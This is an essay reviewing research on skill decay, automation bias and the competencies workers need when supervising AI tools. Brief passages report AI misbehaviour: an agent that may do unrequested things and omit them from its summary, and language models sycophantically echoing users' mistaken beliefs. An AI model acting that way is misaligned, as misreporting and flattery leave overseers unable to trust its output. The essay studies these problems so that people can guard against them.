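*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on what people retain after training. Performance was almost unchanged immediately after training but had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then perform like someone in the bottom tenth of a newly trained class. Skills faded more for thinking tasks than for physical ones, and more for tasks that demand accuracy than for those that demand speed, which fits what happened to the pilots.

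*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* drew on 111 results from training research relevant to employers and found a smaller average loss, of 0.38 standard deviations. Loss was greater after longer gaps, on tasks with greater mental demands, and on closed-loop tasks, which have a definite beginning and end, such as working through a start-up procedure. Loss was not neatly related to time, so the results can't be used to work out how long a gap is safe. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, and criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps.

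All these reviews concern people who have stopped using a skill. Workers with an aid usually still watch the task and do parts of it, which should slow the loss by some unknown amount. The Polish doctors still performed at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it arrived, not many fewer than the 795 before. For forgetting to explain the fall, a skill built over decades would have had to fade within weeks despite regular use. If AI did cause the fall, it seems more likely to have changed the doctors' attention than to have made them forget.

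### Still able, but trying less

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They suppose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who kept that habit when working without AI would miss more polyps, but might recover soon after giving up AI for good, as the Norwegian results would suggest.

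*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect under random assignment. In one experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems, 308 of them with an AI assistant at first. The assisted group did better while they had it. After the experimenters removed it, they got 71% of the last three problems right, a lower share than people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, although the difference was not statistically significant overall. All the participants had solved at least one simple fraction problem beforehand, and it is very unlikely that using an assistant briefly made them forget how. Lower effort is a plausible reason for the gap, but the people who worked alone had also had more practice.

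Inattention and skill loss can also worsen each other. In the cockpit study, the pilots who reported the most thoughts unrelated to flying made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose their skills when they let their minds wander while the computer navigates instead of following along. The study found only a correlation among 16 pilots, so it is equally possible that weaker navigators find it harder to stay interested.

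An employer can get some idea of whether workers have lost a skill or just aren't using it by telling them in advance that they will work a few cases without AI and be scored on them. If their performance returns to normal at once, they still have the skill, and the remedy is to change how they work on ordinary days. If it returns only after some practice, they had probably lost part of the skill.

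### Never learning it in the first place

Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about hand-flying applied only to pilots who had first mastered the skill, and that any cut in early training might invalidate the result. Someone who works with an AI assistant from the start may never have mastered the task unaided.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

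The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. Developers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned by struggling with the errors.

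They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How the developer used the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
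| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The developers in the top three rows did about as well as those with no AI. But they chose their own approach and the groups are tiny, so the result doesn't show that workers need only ask better questions. Curious or capable people may be more likely both to ask for explanations and to do well on quizzes.

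The trial has other limits. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and supported the work through its fellowship programme, describes the participants as "mostly junior", yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The study shows experienced people failing to learn something new, which differs somewhat from a beginner failing to learn a trade. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later. They also had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it.

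Results from other experiments are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of that gap may have existed already. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants kept some of the benefit of AI when they answered follow-up questions without it, with no sign of harm. But those questions were about the task they had just finished and did not require them to solve a new one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure whether people form a skill, but not at the scale of everyday AI use, and that records of everyday use do not show whether anyone is learning. *Epistemic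 Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that experiments of this kind, including Shen and Tamkin's, do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

Even so, the risk to newcomers seems to me the best supported of the three, because it has a simple mechanism and evidence from a randomised trial.

 Experienced workers have at least something to fall back on.

### Which skills to keep

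Few employers can have everyone practise everything the AI does, so they have to choose which parts of a job to keep practising. Shen and Tamkin made a similar choice when they designed their quiz. They left out code writing, because a developer can easily correct a syntax error with a search, and tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which people need to supervise code that AI has written. Similarly, a doctor with an AI scribe can probably get a little slower at typing full notes without much harm, but she still has to be able to pick out what matters in a consultation.

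The skills most worth protecting are those a worker needs to recognise that the aid is wrong, which she uses even when it is running, and those she would need immediately if it stopped. For both, evidence from pilots and from the reviews supports prioritising practice in diagnosis and in keeping track of a situation over practice in manual routines, provided that the worker once learned those routines well. Newcomers first need to build these skills by doing some of the work unaided.

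The research does not establish a standard interval for practice. In the 1971 study, four months without flying was enough to damage thinking skills, and American rules let a pilot go six months without practice before losing the right to fly on instruments. Practice every three or four months is therefore a reasonable first guess for a demanding skill that a worker never otherwise uses. An employer can improve on that guess by testing some workers after two months and others after four or six, then setting the interval shorter than the gap at which scores become unacceptable.

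What people practise also matters. Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than pilots who did not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off" periods in routine work or simulation. Simulation is safer where the aid clearly improves results, because working without it can harm the people the work serves. A doctor could look for polyps in recorded examinations, for example, without putting a patient at risk. Employers may also have to enforce AI-off periods, since in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

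Letting a skill fade is sometimes the right decision. Practice is worthwhile when the loss it prevents in a year, expressed in hours, is greater than the hours spent practising. That loss is the number of times a year a worker needs the skill without the aid, multiplied by the loss that being in practice prevents each time. Suppose a stock clerk has to order by hand twice a year, and being in practice saves three hours each time. An hour of practice a month would take twelve hours a year to save six, so the clerk should stop practising and keep a good set of written instructions. Suppose instead that a pharmacist loses her screening aid on one day a year. If being in practice lowers the chance of a serious error that day by 5 percentage points, and she counts such an error as equal to 1,000 lost hours, the same twelve hours of practice save 50.

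The sum is easy to get wrong for a skill that also helps people check the aid, because *n* then includes every working day. It also treats each worker separately, but a hospital or software company may need only a few people who can still do the task alone. A small group who practise regularly can cover an outage if there is time to call them in, and can teach others if the employer later changes its mind. Such a group could not have helped the crew of flight 447, who had about a minute to diagnose the fault themselves.

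## Which competencies do workers need?

The pilots of flight 447 had practised the right procedure, but practising a procedure does not guarantee that people will recognise when it is needed. Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, *AMC and GM to Part-ORO of Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (EASA, 2021), describes refresher training that focuses on developing pilots' competencies rather than repeating tasks.

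A competency combines knowledge, skill and attitude, and can be observed in what a person does on the job. So that an assessor can judge it, IATA's *Competency Assessment and Evaluation for Pilots, Instructors and Evaluators* (2023), a guide from the airlines' trade association, supplements the description of the behaviour with the conditions in which the person must show it and the standard they must meet. For example, an assessor can grade a doctor on "checks the note drafted by the AI scribe" only after somebody adds a condition, such as the clinic running forty minutes late, and a standard, such as finding at least nine of every ten medicines the scribe left out.

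### From failures to competencies

Workers need different competencies at each stage of an AI system's failure. A worker first has to know that the system handles some cases badly. If it gives an answer in such a case, she has to test it against evidence from another source and decide which to believe. If it gives neither an answer nor a warning, she has to notice the problem herself. If she rejects the output or loses access to the system, she has to do the work without it, often starting from something half finished. She may also have to tell other people what has happened and stop a system that is still acting. She may be tired or rushed throughout.

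| Competency | Condition that calls for it | Knowledge behind it | Behaviour an assessor could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits and signs of failure | Unfamiliar cases, degraded inputs | Which cases the system handles badly, and what its failures look like on screen | Picks out the cases in a batch that the system is likely to get wrong |
| Checking output independently | Silent errors, deliberate manipulation | Where to find evidence that does not come from the system | Looks up the termination clause in the contract before using the summary |
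| Deciding when to accept or override | Advice that conflicts with other evidence | How often the system is right on such cases, and what each kind of mistake costs | Keeps the right answers and changes the wrong ones in a mixed set |
| Noticing what the system has not reported | Missed alarms, long faultless runs | What normal work looks like, and what should have appeared by now | Inspects the gauges at regular intervals when no alert has sounded |
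| Doing the core task unaided | Outages, outputs that need replacing | The reasoning behind the task as well as its steps | Diagnoses a fault to the usual standard with the aid switched off |
| Taking over and using the fallback | Sudden disconnection, partial failure | What state the system leaves the work in, and how long to wait for it | Starts her own notes when the scribe stalls, and marks what is missing |
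| Managing stress and workload | Time pressure, fatigue, overload, surprise | Which tasks can wait, and who could take them | Postpones low-risk alerts instead of approving them unread |
| Communicating, escalating and stopping the system | A system that is still acting, or a problem beyond the worker's authority | Who has to know, who may stop the system, and what stopping it leaves undone | Tells a colleague what she thinks is wrong, halts the agent and confirms that it has halted |

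These competencies overlap, but a worker can have one and lack the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests did not catch. Participants were told that these tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

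Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. In 65 attempts they did more than run the required tests, so few of the failures came from a lack of extra checking. But in 23 attempts the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, participants made a targeted check, examining a risk that the task raised, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and repaired the code in 26. They made the other two repairs without a targeted check.

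One of the tasks shows why a generic check fails. The agent had to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the task also covered. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance did not return to zero.

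An assessor who only counted checks would therefore have passed many people who missed the defect. Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped much, because in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Visible activity is not a good guide either. Participants who fixed a defect went without typing for 62% of the task, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The assessor has to know what error is in the output and see whether the worker does something that could expose it.

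Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that alertness after a visible failure is a poor substitute for a habit of checking. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Giving an AI system good instructions does not seem to make people check its work carefully. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in January 2026. When a conversation produced a finished item such as a document or an app, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Some of them may have tested the product elsewhere, which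 the chat records would not show. Of the 24 behaviours in Anthropic's framework, 13 happen outside the chat, so an employer cannot assess them from chat records alone.

Workers also need the tools and information to use their competencies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that companies and policymakers keep telling users to audit and double-check AI output, but the tools to do so effectively are almost entirely missing. A bank clerk who sees a risk score but none of the data behind it can't check the score independently, however well trained she is.

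### How the mix differs between jobs

Workers who use an AI system for advice spend most of their effort checking the advice and deciding what to do. They rarely need to stop the system, and taking over may be as simple as working on paper. They still need to be able to do the task unaided, even when the system is working, because this helps them check its advice. A pharmacist who can work out a dose herself can compare it with the system's dose and may notice an error before she opens a reference book.

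Supervising an AI agent begins before the agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used software agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Instead, they set limits in advance, agreed a plan with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. For them, knowing a system's limits meant deciding what it should not be allowed to attempt. One kept a list of things that the agent must never delete, and several cut large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately.

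Developers also routinely had to stop agents. One found that correcting an agent that had gone off course did not get it back on track, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Corrections added work that users of single answers don't have, because developers felt they had to review all the code again after each one in case the agent had changed something else. To keep up, they took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same belief that let the silent defects through in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Others assumed the agent had done what its plan described.

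These interviews date from July and August 2025, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers skipped live monitoring partly because they gave agents small, quick tasks. A supervisor whose agent works for hours has more reason to check on it while it works. She also needs the fourth competency far more, because the agent may do something nobody asked for and leave it out of its summary.

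The person who takes over from the system depends most on her ability to do the task unaided, use the fallback and control her own workload. She may not have time to compare evidence carefully, as a user of advice can. Her first task is to find out what state the system has left things in, and her second is often to tell others that she now has control. Since one person may do all three jobs, an employer should assign competencies by task rather than by job title.

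### What the existing lists leave out

Governments, researchers and the airline industry have written lists of what people should be able to do with AI or automation. The broadest is the US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, which sets out a baseline for every worker in every industry. According to LexBlog's *New DOL Guidance Encourages Employer AI Literacy Training* (2026), the framework was published on 13 February 2026 and is voluntary. It has five content areas: understanding how AI works, exploring its uses, directing it, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. Evaluating output is close to the competencies of checking and deciding, and includes comparing facts with trusted sources, looking for missing steps and faulty logic, and applying one's own expertise. The framework concentrates on generative AI and does not cover working without it.

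Zhang and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Workers’ Perspectives on AI Training for Responsible AI Use*, asked workers themselves. They ran a workshop in July 2024 for 39 people from 26 countries and interviewed 17 of them over the following weeks. The participants worked in human resources, labour law, standards and training. Zhang and Lee drew nine training topics from what they said:

1. what AI is and what it can do
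2. which tools exist and what skills they need
3. basic literacies and critical thinking
4. using one's own expertise to test AI output
5. effects on diversity, equity and inclusion
6. gaps and bias in the data behind AI
7. how AI may affect workers' rights
8. how to file a grievance
9. protecting workplace and personal data

The last five topics partly reflect the workshop's design, because its organisers had built each scenario around a threat to workers' rights. In the interviews, one participant feared that junior lawyers would never learn how an organisation works if AI did all their entry-level tasks, but none of the nine topics covers practising without AI.

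The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page on 27 July 2026, has a shorter list for people who oversee systems that the law classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4 requires the maker of such a system to supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things: understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies; stay aware of automation bias; interpret its output correctly; disregard or reverse that output; and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. The paragraph does not require overseers to check the output against outside evidence, although paragraph 5 requires two competent people to verify certain biometric identifications separately. Paragraph 4 also does not cover the work that remains after a halt, such as sorting the patients still waiting when a hospital halts a triage system.

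Airline pilots have by far the fullest list of competencies. EASA recommends nine: application of knowledge, procedures, communication, flying with automation, flying by hand, teamwork, problem-solving, situation awareness and workload management. The list includes 73 observable behaviours under these headings. EASA says all the competencies except application of knowledge come from a manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Because flying with automation and flying by hand are separate competencies, an instructor can pass a pilot on one and fail them on the other.

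| Competency | Labor framework | Nine topics | Article 14(4) | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and signs of failure | Limits in general | Limits in general | Yes | Yes |
| Checking independently | Yes | Yes | Interpretation only | Yes |
| Accepting or overriding | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Noticing what is unreported | Gaps in an output | Missing local context | Monitoring for anomalies | Yes |
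| Core task unaided | No | No | No | Yes |
| Taking over and fallback | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stress and workload | No | No | No | Yes |
| Communicating, escalating, stopping | Reporting misuse | Filing grievances | Stopping only | Yes |

All three lists written for AI omit unaided work, the fallback, and stress and workload. Staff who were taught everything on any one of these lists would be prepared for a wrong answer, but not for a morning without the tool or four hundred alerts in one shift. The omission is understandable in the two general lists, because a framework for every worker in every industry can't name the core task each should be able to do alone, and the US Department of Labor explicitly leaves role-specific skills to employers. It is harder to justify in Article 14, because the overseers it covers are responsible for systems that can affect health and safety.

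The pilots' list does not transfer neatly to office work either. Its behaviours include validating information and checking for "gross errors", which works better for an altitude that is wrong by thousands of feet than for a fluent summary with one clause missing. The list has no separate heading for deciding whether to accept or override advice, so an instructor has to find it in behaviours such as choosing an appropriate level of automation and adapting decisions as the situation changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, argues more generally that overseeing AI takes areas of expertise that older automation did not require. It also extends oversight beyond live intervention to whole systems and to compliance, which are jobs for managers and auditors more than for the person at the screen.

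The eight competencies do not include writing good prompts, protecting confidential data or knowing one's rights at work, all of which belong in a wider course on AI. Bias is a borderline case. A recruiter in Zhang and Lee's study worried that screening software trained on her organisation's past decisions would repeat its prejudices. That would be a silent error, and especially hard to catch, because each rejection might look reasonable until somebody compared hundreds of them.

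### Which rest on experiments?

The case that workers need to be competent at checking, deciding and noticing is the strongest, because experimenters, beginning with Skitka, have measured what happens when people do these things badly. Dissanayake and colleagues also break down where checking fails.

The evidence that workers need to be able to do tasks without AI is more mixed, and it is stronger for newcomers who never learn a task than for experts who might lose the ability to do one. The evidence on taking over from automation comes from the simulator study by Casner and colleagues and from accident reports. The pathology study tested the effect of time pressure, but the case for specific ways to protect rushed workers, such as postponing low-risk items, rests more on professional judgement.

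Workers probably need to know the system's limits to decide where to look, but the experiments give little reason to think that this knowledge protects people by itself. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew that the tests were incomplete, but many people with this kind of knowledge still failed to look in the right place.

The evidence that workers need the competency of communication, escalation and stopping comes almost entirely from expert judgement and accidents. The students in Skitka's first study and the Berlin experiments, and the programmers, all worked alone, so the results can't show whether speaking up would have helped them. Still, flight 447's crew said nothing about the stall warning, which makes it hard to regard the competency as optional.

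All this is evidence that workers need the competencies, but it doesn't show that training supplies them. One result from Dissanayake and colleagues' study is encouraging. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, even though they did extra checks about as often as before. They improved mainly at recognising the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant began to think the questions contained traps.

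### General or job-specific?

Employers have reason to prefer general training because one course can serve a whole company, stays useful when the software changes, and gives newcomers somewhere to start. It can also be enough to prevent some mistakes. One of Zhang and Lee's interviewees described a field office that asked her organisation for a list of publications that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone who knew that chatbots invent references could have searched the catalogue first.

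Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many of the silent defects participants fixed, but those who rated themselves better at Python fixed more. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the ratings were their own, and better programmers may differ in other ways. Even so, the result makes sense, because a person has to understand what a correct bill looks like to think of testing a refund, and experience with agents does not teach that.

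The tutoring study is consistent with this, since its tutors were no better than lay people at the task and hardly any better at judging the AI's advice. A worker's ability to judge such advice seems to depend on whether she can do the task, whatever her title or certificates. For example, a labour official whom Zhang and Lee interviewed had asked an AI system for ideas for training her country's labour officers. She could tell that the answer was wrong because it addressed a problem her country did not have, and because she knew the relevant national data was not yet online.

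Workers can therefore learn from general training that they need to check AI output, but they need knowledge of the job to know what to check. Employers should spend most of the available training hours on job knowledge, using examples and errors from the actual work. This recommendation is based on a correlation in one small study and some consistent cases, and should be revised if a direct comparison favors general training.

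IATA offers a practical way to combine them. It advises airlines to keep the names of competencies and the wording of behaviours almost unchanged, but to set the standards and conditions for each purpose. A private pilot and a professional need the same competencies, but the professional has to show them to a higher standard and in worse weather. A company could likewise keep the same eight headings for everyone who works with AI and set the standards and conditions for each job. For example, a contract reviewer would have to find a missing clause within ten minutes, and a warehouse clerk would have to notice that the stock count for a shelf in front of him is impossible.

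In some jobs, one of the eight competencies, doing the task by hand, will not apply. *Competency Modeling in a Digital Age* gives the example of electric aircraft with eight rotors, which only an AI system can control. Practising manual control would be pointless, and the fallback has to be something other than a person doing the same work, such as a second control system. The paper also argues that employers need to update competency lists more often as AI changes the tasks. For example, if a company replaces an assistant that drafts letters with an agent that also sends them, it needs to add stopping the agent to a list that may have covered only reading drafts.

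## Is it enough to tell people that AI makes mistakes?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how doctors performed when some of ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic suggestions were wrong. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with the help of these suggestions. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's suggestions unchanged. The other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Everyone had 75 minutes, could use ordinary reference sources and was free to ignore ChatGPT.

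Doctors who saw the unchanged suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and doctors who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, according to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan that Akhtar and colleagues registered before the trial. The gap was a little wider for choosing the single best diagnosis, at 90.5% against 76.1%.

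These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three with errors was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors probably never saw an error.

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The same limit applies to the 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, who had all been trained, and to the 72 trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, who did better with warning cues beside the advice. Some of the gap between the trial's two groups was not due to doctors following bad advice, because a doctor who spotted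 a planted error and rejected the suggestion still had to find the diagnosis alone, while a doctor in the other group had help. The trial does show that 20 hours of instruction, part of it on this very problem, was not enough to protect these doctors from wrong advice.

### Lessons compared with no lesson

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave some final-year high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, and compared them with students who had not read it. All the students solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and students who had read it rejected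 more of the correct advice.

Peters and Scharlau tested the effect of telling people to distrust an AI system. Participants classified images, including geometric shapes, with advice from a system whose quality the researchers lowered as the experiment went on. According to their research centre, TRR 318, calling for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

A general warning can backfire if it makes people accept less of everything. Suppose an aid is right in a share *a* of cases, and a warning makes a worker reject an extra share *k* of its answers without making her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In every 100 answers, she then rejects 100 × *k* × (1 − *a*) more wrong ones and 100 × *k* × *a* more right ones. The warning helps on balance only if accepting a wrong answer is more than *a* / (1 − *a*) times as harmful as rejecting a right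 one. That threshold is nine times for an aid that is right nine times in ten, and 49 times for the pharmacist's aid, which is right on 98 prescriptions in 100.

A dangerous drug combination easily passes that test, since rejecting good advice may delay the pharmacist by only a few minutes, but most office errors don't pass it. Puppart and Aru's puzzles were about as favourable to blanket suspicion as a task can be, because half the advice was wrong, making the ratio of right to wrong advice only one. The text still failed to reduce over-reliance.

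Some lessons have worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for middle-school students using a language model for science tasks. Of the 116 students, 76 attended and 40 did not. The workshop explained why models fail and taught habits such as adding context to a prompt and asking follow-up questions. AI for Education, which summarises the results, says that 59% of the trained students asked follow-up questions, against 28% of the others. It adds that the trained students judged more accurately whether the model's answers were correct, but calls the gains modest. Students' confidence about AI did not predict how well they used it.

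The workshop may have helped because, unlike the text, it gave students something to do. That would fit *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), whose respondents mostly knew already that AI makes mistakes and gave low ratings to phrases like "AI can make mistakes". The paper advises designers to replace vague, repeated warnings with clear instructions for checking a result.

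Explanation also seems able to change whether people consult AI at all. In a trial with about 600 people, those who had seen a short lesson on ChatGPT and health said they were less likely to ask it risky medical questions. Their average intention to do so was 2.4 or 2.7 out of 5, depending on the lesson's format, compared with 3.1 for people who had no lesson. Their intentions for low-risk questions did not change, so the lesson did not make them suspicious of every use. But these results are stated intentions, and deciding not to ask a question is easier than finding the mistake in an answer.

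*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied how language models go along with users' mistaken beliefs. Teaching people about AI and prompting reduced the model's direct copying of their wrong rankings and improved its advice. Their errors still spread into the model's answers, though, and where that happened, people's final results were worse. A worker who asks a chatbot to confirm her diagnosis may therefore get her own mistake back and treat it as a second opinion.

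### Teaching people where a system fails

Instead of warning people about AI in general, an employer could tell them which cases a particular system gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures of whether such a pattern is worth teaching:

- Coverage is the number of the system's errors that fit the pattern, divided by all its errors.
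- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers among cases that fit the pattern, divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose an AI tool summarises 1,000 contracts and gets 60 wrong. Eighty of the contracts were scans, and 30 of the faulty summaries came from those. The pattern "scanned contracts" has a coverage of 30/60, or 50%, and an error ratio of 30 faulty summaries to 50 correct ones, or 0.6. A reviewer who learns this pattern can find half the errors by checking the scans, and more than a third of the summaries she checks will be faulty. A pattern such as "long or complicated contracts" might cover more of the errors, but if most of those summaries are correct, she will soon stop checking them.

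Stringham and colleagues then tested whether people could use such patterns. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI model GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 exam questions. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average gain was large. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

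The lesson also made people worse at predicting the model's failures on some topics. Although their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts, it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants had matched these questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned to distrust scanned contracts could become less careful with every contract that arrives as clean text.

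An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues found that the same kind of lesson made no difference to how many questions people answered correctly with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this was the wrong measure, because a person may know that the model is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question herself. That objection is fair for research on teaching methods. But an employer needs correct answers, and the lesson will help with that only if the worker can do the task or pass it to someone who can.

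Better systems may also leave fewer error patterns to teach. Stringham and colleagues sorted school maths problems by skill and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model failed at least one problem in three. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who knew to distrust it on that skill would have had no warning of almost 90% of its errors. Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal more patterns, and both models are now old.

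### Meeting the failure in practice

Another approach is to let the aid fail during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 conference paper by the Berlin psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compares this with a warning. In the study, 23 engineering students came for two four-hour sessions and used an earlier version of the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used.

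On the first day, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use an automated aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred, identified it and listed the steps for dealing with it. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. The students then practised for three 20-minute periods, during which ten faults occurred.

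The aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students, but gave no alert for two of them for the other half. To make sure that nobody overlooked these two, the experimenters asked students to write down every fault they noticed and told them after each period how they had done. The second group's practice was failure-exposure training, in which the aid really fails.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. Students also had to log carbon dioxide readings every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random.

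| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages come from so few people that 18% is two students out of eleven. Even so, the difference at the first missed alarm is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. It also fits the students' earlier behaviour, because those who had experienced missed alarms were already looking at the system more often during the first nine faults, when the aid was working perfectly.

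By the second missed alarm the groups were almost level. The warned students had also experienced a missed alarm by then, and had apparently learned from it what the others had learned from practice. People will therefore learn this lesson on the job without training, but only after a first failure. In the simulator that failure was a disturbance in an imaginary spacecraft's air supply, but in a hospital it could harm a patient.

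### How far the effect spreads

Practice with missed alarms did not improve how students handled wrong diagnoses. Students with and without this practice opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check the aid, and about three quarters of each group followed the false diagnosis at the end. By then, the practised students had seen the aid miss four alarms, two in training and two in the test. A fifth of the students who followed the diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

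The 74% figure is high for this kind of experiment. Manzey and colleagues found a rate of 21% in a companion study with a similar task, so 74% is a poor guide to how often people will follow wrong advice elsewhere. The lack of a difference between the groups matters more, although with 23 students only a large difference would have shown up.

In the companion research, a 2006 experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students practiced with the opposite kind of failure, false diagnoses. They later verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it might fail, but they did not check for problems any more when it reported nothing. Each kind of practice improved only the kind of checking it required.

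A later experiment by a different team showed the same pattern after a longer delay. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation. For some the automation was perfect, for some it missed faults, and for the rest it detected faults but misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all spent three hours with a system that missed some faults and misdiagnosed others. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults. The training had also left people with different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test.

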